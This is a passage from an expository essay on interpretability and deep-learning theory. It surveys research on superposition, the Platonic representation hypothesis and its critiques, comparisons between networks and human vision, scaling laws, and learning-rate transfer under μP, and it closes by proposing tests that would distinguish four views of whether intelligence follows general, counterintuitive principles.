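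Larger networks have room for far more patterns. A thousand neurons allow only 1,000 patterns that don't interfere at all. But a short, standard calculation with random patterns shows that more than 20,000 will fit if we accept an overlap of up to 0.2 between any two, on a scale where identical patterns score 1. This result is hard to believe, like the one about the peel of a 100-dimensional cube.

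To separate the overlapping features, Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute for part of the model, with 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. The substitute copies the original imperfectly, so they checked their conclusions by changing activity inside the original model. Superposition is a good candidate for a general principle because it could apply to any network that has more things to represent than neurons. It contradicts the natural guess that each concept has its own neuron, but it extends Hinton's idea from the 1980s that networks represent things as patterns across many units.

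### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that capable networks are becoming more alike, converging on one statistical model of reality even if some learn from pictures and others from words. These networks could differ much more than networks trained on modular addition, which is a tiny subject with exact answers, because there are many ways to describe the world. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave, who know the outside world only from shadows on a wall.

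The researchers tested this with captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision network represented most similarly. They then found the ten captions that a language model represented most similarly to the picture's own caption, and counted how many of them belonged to those ten pictures. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its results tended to overlap with those of vision networks. In a separate comparison of 78 vision networks, the ones that did well on many tasks also represented pictures more similarly to one another.

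The agreement between vision and language was modest. The highest score was 0.16 out of 1, so on average fewer than two of the ten neighbours matched. Guessing would score about 0.01, since the test used 1,024 pictures. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference.

They also give a mathematical reason to expect convergence. Some networks learn by judging which things occur together, and with enough data they end up representing two things a and b with a similarity of about

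log(P(a and b) ÷ (P(a) × P(b)))

plus a constant. Suppose that thunder and lightning each occur in 1% of scenes and occur together in 0.5%. The fraction is 0.005 ÷ 0.0001, or 50, so they occur together 50 times as often as they would by chance. If every scene has exactly one picture and one caption, the probabilities are the same for both, and so are the similarities. A network trained on pictures and one trained on captions would then arrive at the same arrangement.

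The assumption of one picture and one caption per scene is unrealistic. Huh and colleagues concede that words can't fully convey a total solar eclipse, and that no picture can convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". Colours are a more favourable case. Networks trained only on text arrange colour words much as people perceive the colours. A calculation based on which colours appear together in photographs produces a similar arrangement.

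### How the result depends on the measure

Gröger, Wen and Brbić found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that the usual measures give large networks higher similarity scores. A wide network represents each picture with thousands of numbers, and some of them will match another network's numbers by chance. Depth also raises the scores, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 30-layer networks have 900 pairs of layers that could match by chance, compared with 144 for two 12-layer networks.

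To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions among the pictures and calculated the best match again. They repeated this many times and counted only the amount by which the real score exceeded nearly all the shuffled ones. One standard measure, which compares all the similarities in a collection at once, had a correlation with language ability of 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after. The correlation for the measure based on nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that more capable networks are more alike in which things they place close together, but not in the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian hypothesis, after Plato's student.

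*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this comparison changed two things at once. The nearest-neighbour measure is local and ignores exact distances, while the others cover the whole collection and depend on exact distances. The researchers tested a measure that covers the whole collection but ignores exact distances. They linked all the items in each network with the shortest possible set of connections, then counted how many connections two networks shared. Larger networks still shared more connections, but the trend faded when the distances also had to match.

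Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) raise a more serious objection in *Back into Plato's Cave*. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car may be any other vehicle, because nothing closer is available. Among millions of pictures, a vision network can find a car in the same position, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million, the agreement between a vision network and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

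A score of 0.008 is still far above chance, and the agreement held steady when the researchers increased the number of neighbours as the collection grew. Networks trained on pictures and on text therefore agree about broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions increased agreement only up to a point. Among recent language models, better scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge no longer come with closer agreement with vision models.

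All these studies compare representations without testing what the representations do. Murphy and Brostow (2026) tested this in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*. For each word, they calculated the direction of change in a network's internal activity that would most increase its tendency to produce that word. They then used 1,446 words to fit a single rotation that aligned one network's directions with another's. In a model trained only on text, they subtracted the "dog" direction from the "elephant" direction and rotated the result. When they added this to the activity of a second model that was processing a photograph of a dog, the second model reported an elephant.

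Similar transfers worked between language models and image classifiers trained without any text. This is the best evidence so far that networks share something they use. A rotation preserves angles and distances, so the result also suggests that the networks' geometry is more similar than Gröger and colleagues found. But the match was only approximate, and telling elephants from dogs is the kind of broad distinction that Koepke and colleagues accept the networks share.

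### Networks and brains

The oldest example of a shared solution comes from vision. In 1959, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that some cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to edges at a particular angle. A simple edge detector adds up the brightness on one side of a line and subtracts the brightness on the other, so a blank wall gives zero and the side of a door gives a large number. Networks trained on photographs develop similar detectors in their first layer, although nobody designs them in. Huh and colleagues count this as evidence of convergence.

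Researchers disagree about whether the similarity goes much further. *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022) disputes the common claim that these networks are the best models of how people recognize objects. That claim relies mostly on how accurately networks classify photographs and how well they predict people's mistakes and brain activity. But a network can predict a brain's responses without working like that brain. For example, an elephant's shape and skin appear together in ordinary photographs, so a network that used only skin could predict the responses of a brain that used only shape.

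Researchers can separate the effects of shape and texture by changing one and keeping the other. Robert Geirhos and colleagues did this in 2019 with pictures that combined the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant. People mostly saw a cat, but the networks of the time tended to classify the picture as an elephant. *MindSet* (2024), a collection of tests from psychology, is meant to make such experiments easier.

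Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, report that the mismatch between networks and human vision has grown as networks have become larger and more accurate. This is the opposite of what we would expect if all capable systems were converging. *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice* (2023) replies that Bowers and colleagues' list of failures is best read as a list of things for future models to explain, and that no traditional model of vision succeeds at many of the tasks either. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) review the evidence in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* and call the networks promising but not yet adequate. Edge detectors are a well-established similarity, but detecting edges is only the first step in recognizing anything.

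### Where shared solutions come from

Networks might find similar solutions because intelligence has general principles, or just because they learn from similar data. Edge detectors seem to depend heavily on the data. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field wrote a program to describe small patches of natural photographs using as few active components as possible. It didn't have to recognize anything, but its components became edge detectors because photographs are full of edges. The circles in modular addition likewise reflect the problem, since numbers that wrap around form a loop regardless of what system adds them.

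Agreement between vision and language networks also seems to depend on the data. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that networks trained separately on pictures and on text will learn the same representation, apart from a rotation, if both kinds of data show the same world and training pairs the same states of that world. A text network with 109 million parameters, trained on the text accompanying 940 million web images, agreed better with vision networks than a language model with 72 billion parameters did (0.184 against 0.154).

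But data alone can't explain the agreement, because many solutions fit the same data. Simon and colleagues describe how two image generators with different designs, trained on the same data, can turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures. If the pictures aren't copies of training examples, the generators must also share an inductive bias that determines how they fill the gaps between examples.

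Huh and colleagues propose three reasons why such learners might converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to have the best representation among those they can learn, and networks tend toward simple solutions. Together, these reasons suggest the short principle that capable learners with a similar tendency toward simplicity will find similar solutions if they learn from the same regularities. Most people would find this plausible before studying any networks. It resembles convergent evolution, which gave sharks and dolphins similar shapes and probably produced complex learning several times.

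But the evidence for such a principle comes from a narrow sample. Nearly all the networks in these studies use a few related designs, learn by gradient descent and train on pictures and text that people made. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often aim to imitate human abilities, which could make networks more alike even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. We also can't use the principle to predict what a network will learn unless we can describe the regularities in its data, and that description might be very long.

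### Whether the algorithms stay strange

The clock algorithm is counterintuitive in that few people would have guessed that a network adds by using cosines, but anyone who can tell the time can follow it. The pizza algorithm takes longer to explain, and Zhong and colleagues call it "less intuitive, but comprehensible". Claude's method for 36 + 59 isn't the one taught in schoolbooks, but it resembles how someone might check a restaurant bill, by estimating the total and then making sure of the last digit. In all three cases, the surprise was mainly that a network had found the method, which itself uses ideas people already had.

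Superposition is more likely to keep seeming strange, because nobody can picture 20,000 directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions, even though people can check the arithmetic with three features and two neurons. Researchers who work with such spaces every day rely on calculation and on analogies with two or three dimensions, as physicists do with curved space-time.

However, all of these examples are small or carefully chosen. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* counts a small network's method of addition as a sign that people can understand how AI works, but adds that nobody knows exactly why language models make the chess moves they do. If a chess move depends on ten thousand parts, each as simple as the clock, a person might be unable to follow the whole even if no single part is strange.

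## Whether a predictive theory of learning is emerging

A theory that correctly predicted new facts about learning would be the best evidence that general principles of intelligence exist. People could also check whether it contradicted their expectations. In April 2026, Simon and colleagues argued that researchers are starting to build such a theory for neural networks. They call it learning mechanics, after the branches of physics that describe how forces move objects. In this analogy, the network's parameters are the objects and the gradient of the loss is the force.

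The study of neural networks partly reverses the order of discovery in physics. Physicists watched planets and falling stones for centuries before they found the laws behind the motion. With networks, as the blog post *thoughts on learning mechanics* points out, people already know the basic law because they wrote the training rule. They still lack a short account of what billions of parameters do when they all follow it.

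### The case for learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues give five kinds of evidence, each with a counterpart in physics:

| Evidence | Example from neural networks | Counterpart in physics |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified systems that people can solve exactly | Networks without nonlinear functions | The hydrogen atom |
| Limits that make the mathematics easier | Infinitely wide networks | A gas with infinitely many molecules |
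| Simple laws found by experiment | Loss falls predictably as networks grow | Kepler's laws of planetary motion |
| Rules for choosing the settings | Learning rates that suit any width | The Reynolds number, which predicts when a flow becomes turbulent |
| Behaviour that different systems share | Similar representations in different networks | Different materials that behave alike near a phase transition |

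The simplest solvable network multiplies its input by one weight, then by another. Suppose the right answer is s times the input. If the two weights start out equal and training takes very small steps, their product u grows at the rate

2u(s − u)

While u is close to zero, this rate is too, and the network seems to learn nothing. Then u rises quickly and levels off at s. If u starts at 0.001, it gets halfway to s after about 3.5 units of time when s is 1, but after only 1.9 when s is 2. In 2014 Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed that larger networks of this kind also learn strong patterns before weak ones, in sudden steps. Ordinary networks often learn simpler functions first too, so this may partly explain why they tend to reach simple solutions.

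One of the experimental laws goes against what specialists would have expected. If a loss is shaped like a bowl with curvature k, the gradient at a distance x from the bottom is kx, so one training step with learning rate η takes x to (1 − ηk)x. If η is 0.1 and k is 15, each step halves the distance. If k is 25, each step overshoots and ends up 1.5 times as far away on the other side. The distance shrinks only when k is below 2/η, and the standard analysis of gradient descent assumes that the curvature stays below this threshold during training. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that when networks are trained on all their data at once, the curvature tends to rise to the threshold and hover there, while the loss keeps falling. Other researchers later explained that the overshooting pushes a network towards flatter regions, which brings the curvature back down.

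The demand that learning mechanics be "intuitive" applies to the finished theory, so it is compatible with both the revision view and the continuity view. A theory that only machines could follow would not meet this demand, so Simon and colleagues are in effect betting against the limits view. To choose between revision and continuity, we have to examine the successful parts of the theory.

### Scaling laws

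The loss of a language model measures how badly it predicts text, and it falls along a smooth curve as the model and its training data grow. The most widely used formula comes from a 2022 paper on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. E is the loss no model could avoid, because nobody can predict every next word. The second term is the added loss from having a limited model, and the third is the added loss from having limited text. Researchers find the formula's five constants by fitting it to many training runs.

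Doubling N multiplies the second term by 2^−α and doesn't change the others. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula and got about 0.348 for α and 0.366 for β. Doubling the model therefore removes about 21% of the second term, and doubling the text removes about 22% of the third. Halving the second term takes about seven times as many parameters, and halving the third takes about seven times as many tokens. Suppose a loss of 2.2 consists of 1.8 that is unavoidable, 0.2 from the model's limited size and 0.2 from the limited amount of text. Doubling the model only lowers the loss to about 2.16, and even an infinitely large model couldn't get below 2.0 without more text.

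OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had used these laws to forecast GPT-4's final loss from training runs with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Such a forecast extends a curve but doesn't explain its shape.

The formula is also less certain than the word "law" suggests. The original Chinchilla paper gave β as 0.285. With 100 times the computing power, the optimal model is about 8 times as large under the original exponents and about 11 times as large under the refitted ones. *Skaling* (2026) proposes another formula that usually forecasts larger runs more accurately, and in one test its error on the most distant forecasts was about a sixth as large. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns that the curve's shape may be an artefact of the narrow range of formulas people fit.

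### Where the exponents come from

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, calculated the exponent for data from two properties of text, without adjusting any number to fit the learning curves. Their argument has four steps:

1. Words that are further apart are less strongly related. At a distance of n tokens, the correlation falls roughly as 1/n^c.
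2. A limited sample hides weak correlations. With D tokens the random error is about 1/√D, so a model can only detect connections up to a distance of about D^(1/(2c)).
3. A longer context makes the next word easier to predict, but with diminishing returns. The uncertainty that more context could still remove falls as 1/n^u.
4. Putting the longest usable distance into step 3, the avoidable loss falls as 1/D^(u/(2c)).

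In TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by AI, c is about 0.88 and u about 0.325, which gives an exponent of 0.185. Doubling the training text should therefore let a model use about 48% more context and cut its avoidable loss by 12%. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. The researchers then trained networks from scratch on both collections, and the results matched the predictions, within the margin of error, over most of the range they tested.

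This is the best evidence so far that learning mechanics can predict an exponent and not just measure it. The explanation is also intuitive. A network needs more text to detect weaker correlations for the same reason that a pollster needs four times as many people to detect a difference half as large.

The result has limits. Counting every possible context is impractical, so the researchers estimated u with trained networks, though networks of different designs gave similar values. They tested contexts of a few dozen tokens, while the largest commercial models can take in more than 100,000. They also assumed that a network quickly learns to use any connection it can detect, which they expect is not true of shallow networks.

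In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) defend a rival theory in which the exponents hardly depend on the data. They divide the avoidable loss of a large, well-trained model into three parts. One is inversely proportional to the cube root of training time, one to the network's width, and one to its depth, or number of layers. They attribute the width part to superposition, in which patterns share neurons and interfere less when there are more neurons to share. Doubling both width and depth halves those two parts but multiplies the number of parameters, N, by about eight, so the loss should fall as 1/N^(1/3). The refitted Chinchilla exponents are both close to a third, although Simon and colleagues had written that the exponents do not look like simple fractions.

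Many theorists trace scaling laws to power laws in the data, such as the way word frequencies fall with rank. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) tested this by training a small transformer on random walks instead of text. The walks moved among about 8,000 points joined at random by about 50,000 lines. They contained no power laws, but the transformer's loss still followed one. Power laws in the data therefore can't explain every scaling law. The exponent relating loss to the amount of data also stayed near 0.5 for real text and progressively simpler imitations of it.

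These groups report data exponents of 0.14 to 0.19, about 0.33, and about 0.5. They may all be right under different conditions. Liu and Gore suggest that the statistics of the data matter early in training and that their fixed exponents take over later. Some of the disagreement could also come from curve fitting, because Barkeshli and colleagues found that leaving the unavoidable loss out of the fit can make an exponent look less than half its proper size. Researchers won't have a general theory of scaling until they can predict which exponent a new large model will follow.

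### Learning rates that transfer

The learning rate η sets the size of each training step. Training takes too long if η is too small, and the loss diverges if it is too large. Engineers usually find a good value by trial and error, which takes a lot of compute for a large network. They want to tune a small network and reuse its learning rate on a large one, but under the standard setup the best value shrinks as networks get wider.

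A single unit with n inputs shows why. Suppose each input is 1 or −1, and the output is the sum of the inputs multiplied by their weights. Before training the weights are random, so most of the terms cancel, and weights of about 1/√n give an output of about 1. A training step instead moves every weight in the direction that improves the output, so the effects add up. If each weight changes by η, as it roughly does with the most common training methods, the output changes by nη. With η at 0.001, the change is 0.1 for a unit with 100 inputs but 10 for a unit with 10,000, about ten times the original output.

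The remedy is to divide the learning rate by n, so that a step has the same effect at any width. In 2021 Greg Yang and Edward Hu introduced maximal update parameterization, or μP, which scales the initial weights and learning rates throughout a network so that every layer keeps learning as the width grows. Yang and other colleagues then tuned a network with 40 million parameters and used the same settings to train one with 6.7 billion, which did better than the published results for a GPT-3 model of that size.

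*A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2025) proved that, for linear networks under μP, the best learning rate approaches a fixed, nonzero value as width increases. After one training step, the network's output is a polynomial in the learning rate, η. As the network gets wider, the terms in η² and higher powers vanish, so the loss becomes a parabola in η with its minimum at a fixed learning rate. With one training example whose squared inputs average 1, that learning rate is 1 divided by the number of trained layers, so a very wide network with four trained layers should use 0.25. Under the standard parameterization, the best learning rate moves towards zero as width increases.

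The proof describes what happens as width goes to infinity, but engineers need transfer to work between networks of ordinary size. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (Ghosh et al., 2025) uses artificial examples to show that the best hyperparameters can converge as width grows without transfer saving much computing power. The paper conjectures that training depends mainly on a few directions in parameter space, and that these stabilize at modest widths.

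The argument for μP assumes that the training steps line up with the inputs while the weights do not. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, found that this difference lasted only briefly when they trained language models. For most of training, wide and narrow networks needed steps of the same size relative to their weights, and μP alone made the wide network's steps too small.

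Weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, corrected this. In the version that works best, engineers raise the weight decay by the same factor as they lower the learning rate. After a while, the size of the steps relative to the weights depends only on the product of the two settings, so it is the same at every width. Kosson and colleagues concluded that μP helps mainly by keeping a wide network's early steps small, and they could largely replace it with a slower warm-up.

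Theorists derived a useful rule, but it seems to work partly for a different reason from the one they gave. A correct prediction is weaker evidence for a theory if nobody has checked the steps between the theory's assumptions and the prediction. The original reasoning is also quite ordinary, since it relies on random errors tending to cancel while coordinated changes add up.

### Objections to the programme

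Simon and colleagues expect critics to say that researchers have looked for a theory for decades and would have found one by now if it existed. They reply that deep learning has only worked well since the 2010s, that many more people now study it, and that most sciences took decades to mature. These are good reasons not to give up, but they aren't evidence that a theory exists, because people could say the same about a subject with no compact principles. Results such as the exponent for TinyStories are a better answer to the critics.

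Another objection is that large language models are far too complicated for any theory that starts from first principles. Simon and colleagues accept that a full account is a long way off, and hope for "local theories" of particular parts of training. The rules for learning rates show that such theories can be useful. But hundreds of local theories with nothing to connect them would look a lot like the patchwork view.

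Some critics think researchers need a theory of data rather than a theory of learning. This is the strongest objection, because Cagnetta and colleagues got their exponent by measuring text. Simon and colleagues answer that we need both theories. They are probably right, since Cagnetta and colleagues' derivation of the exponent also requires a network that learns quickly from context. The no-free-lunch theorem also supports this view, because a learner succeeds only when its biases suit its data. But the theory of data is much less developed, and *thoughts on learning mechanics*, which is otherwise sympathetic, reports finding no satisfying one.

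The last objection is that AI will understand itself before people do, so human theorists needn't bother. Simon and colleagues reply that theory is already useful, that people will probably work alongside AI on the major breakthroughs, and that human oversight of AI requires a theory people can understand. *Quick Paper Review*, a critical discussion of their paper on the forum LessWrong, calls this their weakest reply, mainly because its author doubts that the theory is useful yet. It also seems less certain that experts will stay involved after the AI proofs of 2026. The point about oversight is stronger, because people can't use a theory they don't understand to check the systems that found it. The objection concerns who will discover the principles, not whether they exist or will seem strange.

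*Quick Paper Review* also argues that learning mechanics has mostly explained known facts, and that even μP, the main exception, can be found by experiment or derived from a simple toy model. That would make the theory less impressive as a practical achievement, but the continuity view predicts a simple derivation. The paper also criticizes learning mechanics for not trying to explain the algorithms inside any particular network. Simon and colleagues agree that it does not, and compare their work to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology.

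### Whether a theory of training is a theory of intelligence

Surya Ganguli, a physicist and neuroscientist who helped make the TinyStories prediction, wants a theory that also covers brains. His *Toward a Science of Intelligence* (2026) argues for a single science that combines physics, neuroscience and AI.

One of the essay's examples is a finding from physics that in many high-dimensional landscapes, nearly all the valleys lie close to the bottom. Like the peel of a 100-dimensional cube, this is hard to guess, but the reason is easy to follow. In three dimensions, a ball rolling down a hilly landscape can get stuck in a high valley, so we might expect training to get stuck at a high loss. But a level spot is a valley only if the ground rises in every direction. If each direction were independently as likely to curve up as down, a level spot would be a valley one time in four with two directions,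 and less than one time in 10^30 with 100. Directions in real landscapes aren't independent, so this calculation is only a simplified illustration.

Ganguli's comparison of brains and machines shows how much a theory of network training might leave out. Large language models train on about ten trillion words, while a person encounters about 100 million, or 100,000 times fewer. A brain runs on 20 watts, while training a large model can take tens of megawatts. Ganguli suspects that people need fewer words partly because they choose what to investigate and because adults teach children in a sensible order, neither of which appears in the formula for scaling laws.

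Learning mechanics covers only networks that learn by gradient descent, so it is too narrow to be a general principle of intelligence, though parts of it may apply more widely. The random error of 1/√D in the TinyStories derivation comes from statistics, so it limits any learner that relies on correlations between words, including a child. If children learn from far less text than the derivation requires, they must be using other information or stronger assumptions. But the rule for scaling learning rates is unlikely to apply to an animal that doesn't learn by gradient descent.

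A scaling law can forecast a model's loss, which measures how well it predicts text on average, but not whether the model will be able to prove a theorem or plan a journey. Learning mechanics could therefore successfully explain how one kind of system becomes intelligent without explaining what intelligent systems have in common.

### Predictions that would separate the four views

Correct predictions alone won't show whether the principles are counterintuitive. Researchers would also have to record what experts expected beforehand, as the team that discovered emergent misalignment did, and then see what the experts had to change in their thinking to understand the result.

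| View | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Revision | A theory predicts results that most experts bet against, and they have to give up a basic belief to understand why |
| Continuity | A theory predicts new results, and experts can derive them from ideas they already accept |
| Patchwork | Each new kind of network or data keeps needing its own formula |
| Limits | AI systems find a theory that makes correct predictions, but experts still can't follow it after long study |

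The dispute over exponents would make a good test. Researchers could choose several kinds of data not yet used for this purpose, such as music, computer code and birdsong, and measure how quickly correlations and uncertainty fall with distance in each. They would publish the exponents that follow from Cagnetta and colleagues' formula, alongside Liu and Gore's prediction of about a third for large, well-trained models. They would also ask other experts for forecasts. Then they would train networks of several designs long enough to cover the early and late stages.

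If either formula worked in every case, a few lines of mathematics would describe learning in very different subjects, which would be hard to explain on the patchwork view. If both failed, the patchwork view would gain a little support, but someone might still find a better formula. The success of either formula would lend little support to the revision view, because both derivations use ideas that statisticians and physicists already accept. Strong support for that view would require experts to be confidently wrong about the exponents and to trace their error to a belief they had relied on.
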